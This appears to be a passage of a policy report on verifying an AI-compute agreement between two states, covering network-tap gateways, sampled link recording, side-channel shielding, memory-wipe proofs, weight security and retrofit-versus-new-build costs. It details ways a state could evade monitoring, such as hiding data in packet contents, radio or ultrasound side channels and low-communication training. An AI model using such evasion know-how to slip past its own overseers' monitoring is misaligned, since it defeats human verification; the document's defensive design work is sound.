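*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, written partly by researchers at Oxford, describes a gateway that would clean the traffic as well as record it. The design handles an incoming request in four steps:

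1. B's equipment decrypts the request at the edge of the data center.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and changes the packet's timing.
3. It hashes the contents, and both states receive the hash.
4. The cleaned packet continues to the chips. The answer takes the same path in reverse.

The replacement values have to be random, since an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. But if either state chose them alone, it could hide messages in them. The two states therefore generate them jointly, the same way they choose audit samples. If B also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and B keeps the keys for later audits.

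B could still run a forbidden job behind the gateway, but would find it hard to get the results out. B could hide data in the contents of a packet, for example in the last digits of a temperature reading. The agreement would have to limit such readings, and replay would check the model's answers. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second, or a megabyte a day, could still get through. That is far too little for training, but nobody has tested the estimate on real traffic. Whether outside taps are enough by themselves depends largely on this number.

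Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans the headers and timing of network traffic, using a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need the same functions in fixed circuits, and nobody has made that version. The gateway's designers expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. The gateway would also need backup parts, because all traffic passes through it. Cankaya estimates that each hour a 256-chip unit is cut off costs its owner about $4,000 in lost sales.

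### Limits on the internal links

Outside taps can miss work that stays within the building, so A may also want evidence from the links between chips, but those links carry too much data to record in full. In Cankaya's example, the links from one 256-chip unit to others can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times what the unit sends to the outside world.

Sampling makes this manageable. Engineers put a glass splitter on every link, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. At a sampling rate of 0.01 percent, a training run that exchanged 2 terabytes at every step would still leave about 200 megabytes per step in the sample. B can't predict which part A will capture, and the captured numbers are distinctive enough to compare with B's declared work. Cankaya estimates the cost at 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost, depending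 on which links A wants to cover. Recording fingerprints of all storage traffic, to show what models and data the chips load, would add 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

A splitter diverts some of the light, and fast links can lose only a little before they fail. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that some links already receive much weaker light than others. A splitter that takes 10 percent of the light would cause more links to fail, while one that takes 5 percent produces a copy that is harder to read. Some short links also use a wide type of fiber that doesn't suit splitters. Replacing that equipment in an existing cluster would cost about 1 percent of the total, compared with 0.1 percent if the owner had chosen suitable fiber at the start.

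Copper wires, which connect the chips inside many modern racks, are even harder to tap. Either the tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, or the maker of the network switch has to add a monitoring output. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing can begin. Until then, up to 72 chips can exchange data inside one rack without the data passing through a tap. Some of Google's pods join more than 9,000 chips, enough to train a leading model without sending any data between pods.

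For clusters that are allowed only to run models, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the network that joins the racks. The remaining network would still be fast, so an outside reviewer of the plan suggested limiting each rack to 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

B could respond with training methods that need less communication. One group trained a model with 72 billion weights by compressing each update 146-fold and sending it only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion weights and each step took ten seconds, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending updates for every 5 minutes of computing. That would make training about ten times slower, but not impossible. The group used only 20 copies of its model, and a large data center would need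 thousands, so the real slowdown could be much greater. The limit would also hinder legitimate work with video.

### Shielding and sensors

B could try to avoid the cables by sending data through side channels. In experiments cited by MIRI, one program made ordinary memory chips emit radio signals that carried 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, and purpose-built devices used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through 6 centimeters of steel.

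MIRI's design tries to hold hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, because blocking it completely would cost far more. The upper limit on any channel follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the number of bits per second, B the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Limiting a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the hidden signal.

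Metal walls around each group of racks weaken the signal from any hidden transmitter, and a jammer inside them adds noise. A's sensors can still detect the transmitter because A knows the exact pattern of the noise and can subtract it. Researchers have reduced such noise about 8,000-fold with ordinary radio equipment. To avoid detection, B would therefore have to transmit so faintly that the jammer would drown out the signal.

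Other channels need their own barriers:

- **Power cables:** Filters remove the high frequencies, but a group of eight racks has 64 cables, and the low frequencies that remain could together carry 640,000 bits per second or more. Jamming can reduce each cable to tens of bits per second.
- **Cooling water:** The water falls through air into a transparent tank, which breaks the path for both sound and electricity.
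- **Floors and racks:** Gaps and soft mounts block vibration. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their value. The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, and nobody has built the full design. The most uncertain part is the price of the power filters, which manufacturers now make mostly to order and by hand. If A and B were in a hurry, they could start by protecting against leaks through radio emissions and power cables, which carry a lot of data even without hidden devices, and add the other protections as production increased.

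### Memory wipes

Suppose B has been training in secret inside a rack that A can't monitor. The results accumulate in the rack's memory until B can smuggle them out. A memory wipe requires B to overwrite all of the rack's memory, which erases the results. The rack then reloads only approved models and software.

A can't rely on B's claim to have wiped the memory, so it makes B fill the memory with data that A can check. A sends a starting number, and B's machines use it to calculate a long series of values, each a hash of earlier ones, until the memory is full. A then asks for the values at random locations and sets a short time limit for each answer. If B had kept a secret file in place of some values, it would have to recalculate them when asked. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* sets the limit at one millisecond, in which the processor it tested can compute about 40,900 hashes. Recalculating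 a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, so B would answer too late.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has run the complete method only on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The wipe covered more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. On a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the firm measured how fast the processors could calculate hashes and how fast a disk could store them.

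The disk was the bottleneck in the wipe. Its maker advertised a write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but the speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a newer Nvidia system with 15 terabytes of disk would need about 24 hours. The widely quoted 24-hour figure is a projection from one drive, and nobody has timed the wipe of a full rack.

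The faster variant wipes only the working memory of the processors and AI chips, not the disks. Filling 130 gigabytes as one long series would take about 61 hours, because the method discards most of the values it calculates. Amodo instead divides the memory into many small blocks and fills them in parallel. Each block's series is just long enough that B can't recalculate a missing value in time. Scaling up the H200 measurements gives an estimate of about 43 minutes for one tray in a rack of newer Nvidia chips.

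If the wipe skips the disks, 270 terabytes would remain unwiped in a rack of 18 trays with 15 terabytes each, enough for hundreds of copies of a leading model. This probably explains why the outside reviewer of Plan A understood the wipe to leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. Amodo Design expects a wipe that includes the disks to leave less than 1 gigabyte. The firm is considering whether data centers could keep disks outside the racks, so that the 43-minute version would cover nearly everything. Splitting each system's 15 terabytes across four equal drives that B could fill in parallel would cut the wiping time from 24 hours to about six.

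All the memory B could use to move data has to be full at the same time, or B could copy a secret file to one machine while wiping another. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it. A needs to make about 1.5 million random checks to have a 95 percent chance of detecting 1 missing gigabyte in a rack that stores 500 terabytes. The checks would take 25 minutes if A ran them one after another at a millisecond each.

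How often to wipe depends on how fast data can leave. With each rack limited to 10 megabytes per second, a daily wipe would erase a full set of updates for a trillion-weight model before B could finish sending it. Compressed updates would take much less time to send. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that wipes every few minutes would probably make training with current methods infeasible, but even Amodo's faster variant takes too long to run that often.

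### Acceptance tests

Before the monitoring counts toward the agreement, A and B need to know that it works in this building. Engineers can test each part with a case whose correct result they already know. MIRI suggests testing an enclosure by switching on a jammer inside and measuring what leaks out. To test a tap, engineers can send known files through it and check that both states receive the expected fingerprints. To test a memory wipe, they can hide a file and see whether A's questions reveal it.

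A harder test would have a mixed team run a forbidden job on the live cluster and try to get the results out unnoticed. If ten different attempts all failed, A would know that the obvious methods don't work, although B might be holding back a better one. The team should repeat the test after every major repair, since a technician can create a gap by reconnecting a cable wrongly.

Hardly any of this equipment is ready for such a test. A progress report from Amodo grades the 17 engineering tasks behind taps and replay. According to *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, the report listed only four tasks as active and seven as not on track. The tasks not on track include physical security, audits, and ways to confirm that taps are correctly installed, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. These parts of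 a retrofit depend least on new computing technology, which suggests that the field has put more effort into devices than into the facilities that house them.

Two pilots should produce better evidence. Amodo Design is combining taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid, a startup, is fitting monitors to racks in a research cluster, and a government-funded team attacks the monitors and publishes the results, including failures. Within 18 months, Lucid wants to have a complete system in a production-grade data center and a competent team paid to break it. On that schedule, if A and B signed an agreement in early 2027, the equipment they installed would not yet have survived a serious attack.

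### What the parts cost together

The estimates for the separate parts come from different studies that calculate the cost of a data center slightly differently, so their sum is rough.

| Part of the retrofit | Share of the cluster's cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside links | About 0.01% or less | Parts prices and traffic estimates |
| Taps on storage links | 0.3–0.5% | Parts prices and traffic estimates |
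| Sampling of links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | Parts prices, with optical limits unresolved |
| Shielding, filters and sensors | 0.1–0.5% | Three-week desk study |
| Total | 0.6–2.5% | |

Retrofitting a $9.3 billion data center would cost about $56 million to $233 million in total. That is well within the 10 percent target, but it meets the 1 percent target only if most of the costs fall at the low end of their estimates. Adding only outside taps and shielding would cost 0.5 percent or less of the data center's price.

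Lost computing time could cost more than the equipment. A 43-minute wipe every day takes up 3 percent of the cluster's time for as long as the agreement lasts, and a 24-hour wipe every week takes up 14 percent. A weekly 43-minute wipe would take up only 0.4 percent, but would give B seven times as long between wipes to smuggle out results. The states might therefore save money by paying for tighter limits on the links and wiping less often.

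### What a retrofit can and cannot add

The same building also has to protect B's weights from theft, and some of the measures SL5 requires are much easier to add than others.

| Group | Examples | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Can be added | Guards, cameras, staff vetting, approval by two people, paired encryption devices, outside taps | Money and a few months' work |
| Can be added at heavy cost | Complete radio shielding, separate rooms for weight enclaves, an air gap for a cluster that serves customers, new fiber equipment | Long shutdowns and lost business |
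| Cannot be added | Chip memory that the host computer can never read, chips that erase their secrets when someone opens them, proof that nobody ever tampered with the building | The feature has to be in the silicon, or somebody had to guard the site from the start |

Complete shielding belongs in the middle group because AI racks need so much air, water and power, and every opening for these weakens the enclosure. MIRI's cheaper design relies on jamming to compensate for signal leaks. An owner might have to empty a hall and rebuild its power and cooling to install the shielding in the SL5 draft or create a room that meets ICD 705.

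For the last group, spending more on the same building doesn't help. New firmware can't add a circuit that a chip lacks, so B would have to replace the chips. Inspectors can scan a wall, but finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. MIRI notes that standard, portable parts are easier to check against their design than a building's structure is. A retrofit also can't retrieve weights that someone copied before it began.

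These gaps do much less damage to verification than to the protection of weights. The monitoring is designed to work even if B's chips are hostile, and it needs only a good chance of detecting a large violation. Suppose a device hidden in the foundations leaks 5 kilobits per second. It would take about a century to send one 2-terabyte exchange of training updates, so A can ignore that risk. But the same device could leak a signing key in a twentieth of a second and 10 megabytes of secret source code in under five hours.

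Serving customers creates an even larger gap. The 200,000-chip data center in Cankaya's example sends out 600 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in 13 seconds. Even if B removed all the packaging and sent only the text, a connection fast enough for its customers could carry the weights in about 14 minutes. An egress cap can't protect a model at these speeds. If an intruder sent the weights out through a tapped link, the taps would fingerprint every packet and a later audit might reveal the theft, but only after the thief had a working copy.

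A retrofit may therefore let A verify how B uses a cluster without raising the security of the weights there to SL5. The agreement should certify clusters separately for verification and for weight security. A retrofitted cluster could join the list of sites where A can check B's work while running only models whose theft both states could tolerate. B would have to keep its most valuable weights offline or in a better-protected building.

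## Building a secure cluster from scratch and comparing the costs

An owner who starts with an empty site can include protections that are costly or impossible to add later, but has to wait for the new cluster to be built. The cost of waiting depends mainly on whether the old clusters may keep running in the meantime.

### RAND's secure inference data center

In August 2026, RAND published a design for a purpose-built inference data center meant to reach SL5. It would run finished models and do no training, which removes much of the difficulty of reaching SL5. A training site has to take in huge amounts of outside data, accept new code every day and move very large files, while an inference site loads one set of weights and then handles short pieces of text.

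The design divides the site into strict partitions and uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Suppose an emergency agency asks the model about a failing dam. The question could enter through one diode, go to a partition that checks its format, and then reach the partition that holds the weights. The answer would leave by a separate route. Most intrusions depend on an exchange of messages, but an intruder who slipped a harmful program in with the question would get no reply through the same link. The intruder would also have to take over the outgoing route, which still needs an egress cap because answers can carry stolen data.

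The sender on a one-way link never learns whether a message arrived. Ordinary internet software relies on such confirmations, so engineers need special rules for passing messages between partitions. RAND calls for formally proving these rules, which is easier if the site has few features.

A few months earlier, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) listed five similar design choices. The last column of this table gives the likely benefit of each.

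| Topic | Choice | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The service may be slow or intermittent | Nobody has to skip a check to keep it running |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote logins or frequent updates to attack |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Fewer unneeded features that may contain flaws |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in an altered part |
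| People | As few on site as possible | Fewer insiders to recruit |

Comer and Young used a method called STPA, which starts with the losses an owner wants to prevent and works back to the rules that each part of the system must follow. They listed the steps in a generic data center's work, cut every unnecessary step and feature, and set limits on what remained. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center, as a retrofit does, "has limited upside".

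RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would suit work that can wait overnight. If users sent questions during the day and collected the answers the next morning, 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would total about 80 megabytes. Sending them out over eight hours would require about 22 kilobits per second, and copying out a trillion-weight model at that rate would take more than ten years. But the 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's example answers 17 billion requests a day, so a large commercial service could not work this way.

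Maintenance would also be slow. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and technicians came once a year, the owner would have to install about 5 percent more chips than the work required. The site's model would fall behind the best ones unless the owner had a supervised way to bring in new weights.

RAND says owners can build such sites today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable. Its view changed partly because a site that never trains a model or serves the public can do without some of the missing equipment. But RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so "proven" applies to the individual components. Nobody has yet shown that a complete site can withstand an attack by a state.

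### What happened to the US embassy in Moscow

Partitions and one-way links do not protect against another data path hidden in the walls. The new US embassy in Moscow is the best-documented case of a state hiding such a path during construction.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would build the foundations and structure with its own materials, while the owner would finish the inside of the top four floors with its own workers. Both countries had to move in at the same time. The Americans therefore expected a secure zone, but it would rest on a structure that Soviet workers had built.

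*Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990) describes the construction of the office building, which began in 1979. Soviet workers used columns and beams cast off-site. The contract allowed only nine American supervisors, and sometimes as few as five were present. In 1980 Victor Sheymov, who had defected from the KGB, warned that the Soviet security service planned to hide devices in the concrete and steel, tunnel to the foundations, and later add more devices in furniture and equipment. American officials received independent confirmation in 1982 but did not stop the work until 1985.

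Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman and a sharp critic of the State Department, thought there were probably two reasons for the delay: diplomats wanted the building and feared a dispute, and intelligence officials were confident that they could find and remove every device. The intelligence officials were wrong. An official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*, that by 1988 the studies had all concluded that the United States would have to rebuild.

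Congress had set aside $192 million for the embassy complex by March 1987, according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Eighty changes to contracts with American firms had added about $10.9 million, partly because of new security requirements. Three years later, when the office building was about 65 percent complete, GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) put the cost of demolishing and rebuilding it at $270 million, mostly for security.

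The State Department had considered three other options, costing between $222 million and $336 million. It could tear the building down to the fourth floor, build new offices elsewhere and turn the old structure into apartments, or build a secure annex on another site and use the old structure for unclassified work. Instead, workers removed the floors above the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The builders were American firms with top secret clearance, using American materials. Staff could move in from May 2000, nearly 15 years after the work had stopped.

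The Soviets protected their own new embassy in Washington much better. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) reports that they found listening devices in building materials, including a toilet partition. They then inspected everything that arrived and assigned eight people to watch the construction, and nothing moved on the site without their approval. The Americans had nine observers, so the Soviets probably did better because they could refuse materials.

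Even a full confession might not have saved the Moscow building. The Soviets eventually handed over plans of their devices, but the US ambassador said people would believe they had withheld a quarter of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. State A would have the same problem if state B admitted to altering a data center and listed the alterations.

The embassy comparison has limits. A bug in an embassy can be valuable even if it picks up only a few words, but a device that leaks data slowly is little use for stealing weights or training a model. B would also build most of its clusters on its own land with its own contractors. The comparison fits better for a cluster that B builds abroad, a joint site on one side's territory, or any building full of imported parts.

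### What watched construction can add

On a new site, inspectors can examine each layer before the next one covers it. Workers can pour concrete on site instead of bringing in finished columns, and inspectors can photograph the steel before the pour. Inspectors can also test the shielding before anyone installs a rack. If a wall later looks suspicious, they can compare a scan of it with the photographs.

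Random selection, which nuclear inspectors use for their instruments, also helps with parts made elsewhere. If the inspectors randomly pick four transformers from a finished batch of 100, a rival that has altered one transformer in the batch has a 4 percent chance of getting it into the site. This doesn't work for custom parts, because the factory knows where they are going.

However, suppliers are hard to replace. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that one Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small management chips that monitor servers, and that buyers wait years for some other essential components. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control the whole supply chain, from mining to final installation. Probably neither A nor B could do that for a leading cluster. A new site can at least use fewer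 kinds of parts and leave time to test them, if the owner orders them early.

The owner can also choose chips for their security, but commercial chips do not yet have all the features the SL5 draft requires. Builders can prepare for later chips by giving each partition spare power, cooling and space.

Choosing a suitable location can prevent several problems at little cost. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, such as those with advanced military hardware, so that inspections are less threatening. Distance from public roads and neighboring buildings also makes eavesdropping harder. Sabotage also needs attention at the design stage. Harris and Harris describe an assessment that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data center for six months or more, and that simple additions could block the cheapest versions of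 such an attack.

### A site that both states control

RAND's design is for an owner that trusts itself. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that A and B would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a country close to neither. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory in the building, in case someone attacked the data center.

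The neutral site would mainly run audits on data that each state brought from its own data centers, then erase the data. Compared with an auditing room in B's own building, the site gives A more assurance that B hasn't interfered with the equipment, but it gives B less assurance that its secrets are safe, because they have to travel abroad. A destructive wipe would do B little harm if the site held only copies for an audit, but it could destroy months of work if B were training a model there.

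New equipment could pass through a related facility where engineers from both sides test it together, because if they took turns, whichever side had it last could alter it. Harack and colleagues suggest, in an idea they call highly speculative, that such a facility could also check small data centers built into shipping containers. An army could then take a sealed container to a secret location while its monitors continued to report. The whole container might have to come back if a chip broke, and precise readings from the monitors could reveal its location.

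If software could not settle a dispute at the neutral site, human assessors could examine the data inside. They would then have to live apart from most of society for a time so that they could not pass on what they had seen. The site might send out its verdict by something as simple as a flag visible from far away. If the site is completely isolated, its monitors are isolated too, so each state needs some way to tell that nobody has tampered with them.

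The two states could also use neutral sites for ordinary training and inference. Audited data would never have to leave the building, and there would be fewer places to watch. A state that left the agreement would probably lose the chips it had placed there. If B kept a fifth of a $40 billion fleet at neutral sites, leaving would cost it $8 billion in hardware. That loss would raise C, the cost of being caught, in the earlier deterrence formula. Using neutral sites also gives the host country some power over B. Harack and colleagues would reduce that power by using several sites in different countries.

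Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction could plausibly start immediately. They added that the security problems had no publicly known robust solution, and that joint verification would make them harder. RAND's later design addresses some of those problems, but it minimizes people and outside equipment. A joint site has to admit inspectors and devices from both states. Harack and colleagues also considered reusing an existing building, but examining every inch might use up much of the time saved.

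### Why the advice conflicts

Thiergart and colleagues say that the SL5 capabilities in their draft "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that including security from the outset is simpler, more cost-effective and sometimes necessary. In MIRI's work, by contrast, Cankaya treats retrofitting as a requirement and wants the equipment in place within weeks or months.

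Most of this conflict comes from their different aims.

| | Stopping theft of weights | Verifying how a cluster is used |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | Outsiders and insiders working against the owner | The owner |
| Failure | One complete copy leaves | A large violation goes unnoticed |
| Tolerable hidden leak | Almost none for keys and training methods | A few kilobits per second |
| Deadline | Before the valuable model exists | Soon after the agreement starts |
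| Preferred approach | New build | Retrofit |

IAPS and Cankaya also start from different cases, and each can be right about its own. IAPS considers data centers that companies have yet to build, where the owner pays only for the added security, while Cankaya considers clusters that are already running, where a new build means paying for a second site.

Each side's argument also depends on conditions that could change. If governments gave five years' notice before an agreement took effect, MIRI would have less reason to insist on existing buildings. If only criminals wanted the weights, SL3 would be enough and most owners could stay where they were.

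People concerned with theft disagree about how secure an existing building can be made. One AI security expert told Harris and Harris that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new facilities, and several other specialists agreed. Outsiders cannot easily test this judgment, because most of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris themselves want any American superintelligence project to have a new data center. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, but leaves open whether some could be retrofitted and asks the US government to study which ones.

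Companies are meanwhile building more data centers that would need a retrofit. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend over a trillion dollars on infrastructure by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. IAPS found that the data centers now being built were not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. It attributes this partly to incentives, since a company would bear only some of the harm from a theft. Builders also lack a complete standard to follow, because NIST's July 2026 draft covers only the computing environment.

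### An illustrative cost comparison

In this illustrative example, a cluster costs $40 billion and lasts five years, so each year of use is worth $8 billion. A retrofit costs 1 percent of the price, or $0.4 billion, and slows the cluster by 6 percent, which costs $0.48 billion a year. A new secure site takes two years to build, can use the same chips, and adds no slowdown. S is the extra money the owner spends on the secure site.

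| Choice | Equipment and building | Lost use over five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit the old cluster | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Switch it off and wait for the new site | S | $16 billion | $16 billion + S |
| Run it without monitoring, then move | S | None | S |
| Retrofit it, then move after two years | $0.4 billion + S | $0.96 billion | $1.36 billion + S |

If the old cluster would otherwise have to stop, the retrofit is far cheaper. The longest wait that would cost no more than the retrofit, in years, is

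T = R / V + 5L

Here R is the price of the retrofit, V is the value of a year's use and L is the share of performance lost. With these figures, T is 0.35 years, or about four months. T changes little with V. If V were only $2 billion, T would be six months, and if V were $16 billion, T would be just under four months. A two-month shutdown to install the retrofit would add two months to T. Harris and Harris note that a data center can take well over a year to build, so a new site would almost never be ready in time.

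The third option looks cheapest if S is small, but A would have no evidence from B's cluster for two years. A might accept this gap if B's cluster ran only old models, or if evidence from other sources, such as intelligence work, was good enough. Otherwise the realistic options are keeping the retrofit for five years or moving after two. On these figures, moving saves money only if S is below $1.44 billion, or 3.6 percent of the cluster's price.

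S, the extra cost of security, is the least certain number in the comparison. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to require tens of billions of dollars, but that covers the whole program. The Moscow embassy gives a rough upper bound. Security made up more than half of the $270 million estimate, so it more than doubled the price of the building. If the building, power and cooling made up a quarter of the $40 billion cluster's price, doubling that part would add $10 billion. A data center at home should cost less to protect than an embassy in a rival's capital. But even a fifth of that premium, $2 billion, would be too much to justify moving the whole cluster just to avoid the cost of monitoring.

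Published estimates can replace some of the assumptions. The separate estimates for retrofit equipment add up to 0.6 to 2.5 percent of a cluster's price, or $0.24 billion to $1 billion here. A 43-minute memory wipe every day would take up 3 percent of the cluster's time. With those inputs, a retrofit would cost about $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion over five years. An expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 measures would take at least one and a half to two years. At $8 billion a year, that wait would cost $12 billion to $16 billion. The 6 percent slowdown and the $40 billion price remain assumptions, but the price does not affect the ranking if the other costs scale with it. For a cluster the size of xAI's $9.3 billion Colossus 1, the first two rows would be about $0.65 billion and $3.7 billion plus S.

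None of this includes the cost of a theft, which is the main reason to build a new site. Suppose B builds a small secure site with 2 percent of the cluster's capacity. It would cost $0.8 billion at ordinary prices, or $1.6 billion if security doubles the cost. Suppose also that the most valuable weights have a 15 percent chance of being stolen each year from a retrofitted cluster and a 3 percent chance from the small site. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 56 percent at the retrofitted cluster and 14 percent at the small site. The small site is then worth building if a theft would cost B more than about $3.9 billion. If the site only halved the yearly risk, the threshold would be about $6.9 billion.

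Those probabilities are guesses, but the thresholds are low compared with the possible losses. RAND's strongest class of attacker might spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and a state would spend that much only if it valued the weights at more than that. The owner could lose much more than the thief gained, especially if the theft ended the agreement.

### Choosing between them

States A and B could take the decision for each cluster in this order.

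1. **List the models the cluster will hold.** If both states could tolerate the theft of every one of them, a retrofit is enough.
2. **Set the date when monitoring must begin.** If a new site cannot be ready by then, retrofit the old cluster or restrict what it may run.
3. **Decide whether the old cluster may keep running.** If it must stop until it is secure, count every month of construction as lost use.
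4. **Find the smallest set of weights that needs SL5.** Estimate how many chips it takes to run those models for the work that really needs them.
5. **Compare the extra cost of a secure site with the expected loss from theft.** Include the harm to the other members of the agreement.
6. **Agree on who may build and inspect the site before any work starts.** Give the inspectors the power to reject materials and stop construction.
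7. **Apply the new standard to every later cluster.** When chips wear out, their replacements can go into buildings designed for inspection.

Timing matters in the sixth step. The 1972 embassy agreement required both countries to move into their new embassies at the same time, but the Americans let the Soviets start building in Washington in 1977. By the time the United States had a construction contract in Moscow in 1979, the Soviet housing in Washington was almost complete, and Hyde argues that the United States had lost most of its leverage. A and B could avoid this by opening their secure sites in matched stages, so that neither could use its site until the other's had passed the same inspection.

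For most large developers, these steps lead to a mixed arrangement. B retrofits its big clusters for models whose theft both states could tolerate, and builds a small new site for its most valuable weights and for audits. With the illustrative figures, the retrofit and the small site together cost $4.4 billion over five years, compared with at least $16 billion for switching off the old cluster and waiting. The small site would also be large enough to be useful, because a leading model can run on a few racks, and the site would have 100 if half of the original $0.8 billion went on racks at $4 million each.

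Nevo's plan follows a similar sequence. It begins with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites would test the security measures, do sensitive work for the government and, in an emergency, secure models found to be dangerous only after training. Harris and Harris would start even smaller, with one to eight chips that attackers could try to break before anyone paid for a building.

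The weights and the audits should be in separate rooms, though. RAND's design keeps outsiders and their equipment away from the weights, while an audit brings A's computers close to B's secrets. B could put two separate buildings on one site, or keep the weights in its own country and hold the audits in a neutral one. The audit building would receive only the records and models selected by the random draw. In Cankaya's example of a large data center, a day's outside traffic fills 6.5 petabytes. If the draw selected one-thousandth of that, a courier could carry the 6.5 terabytes on a few encrypted drives.

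The main weakness of the mixed arrangement is that B may need its best model in more places than the small site can serve. Engineers will want it for research, and companies will want to sell it. Each extra copy on a retrofitted cluster brings back the risk the new site was meant to remove. The agreement could let B move a model to the large clusters once newer models had made it less valuable to a thief, with both states approving each move. If construction ran late, the restricted weights would stay offline and the large clusters could continue their other work.
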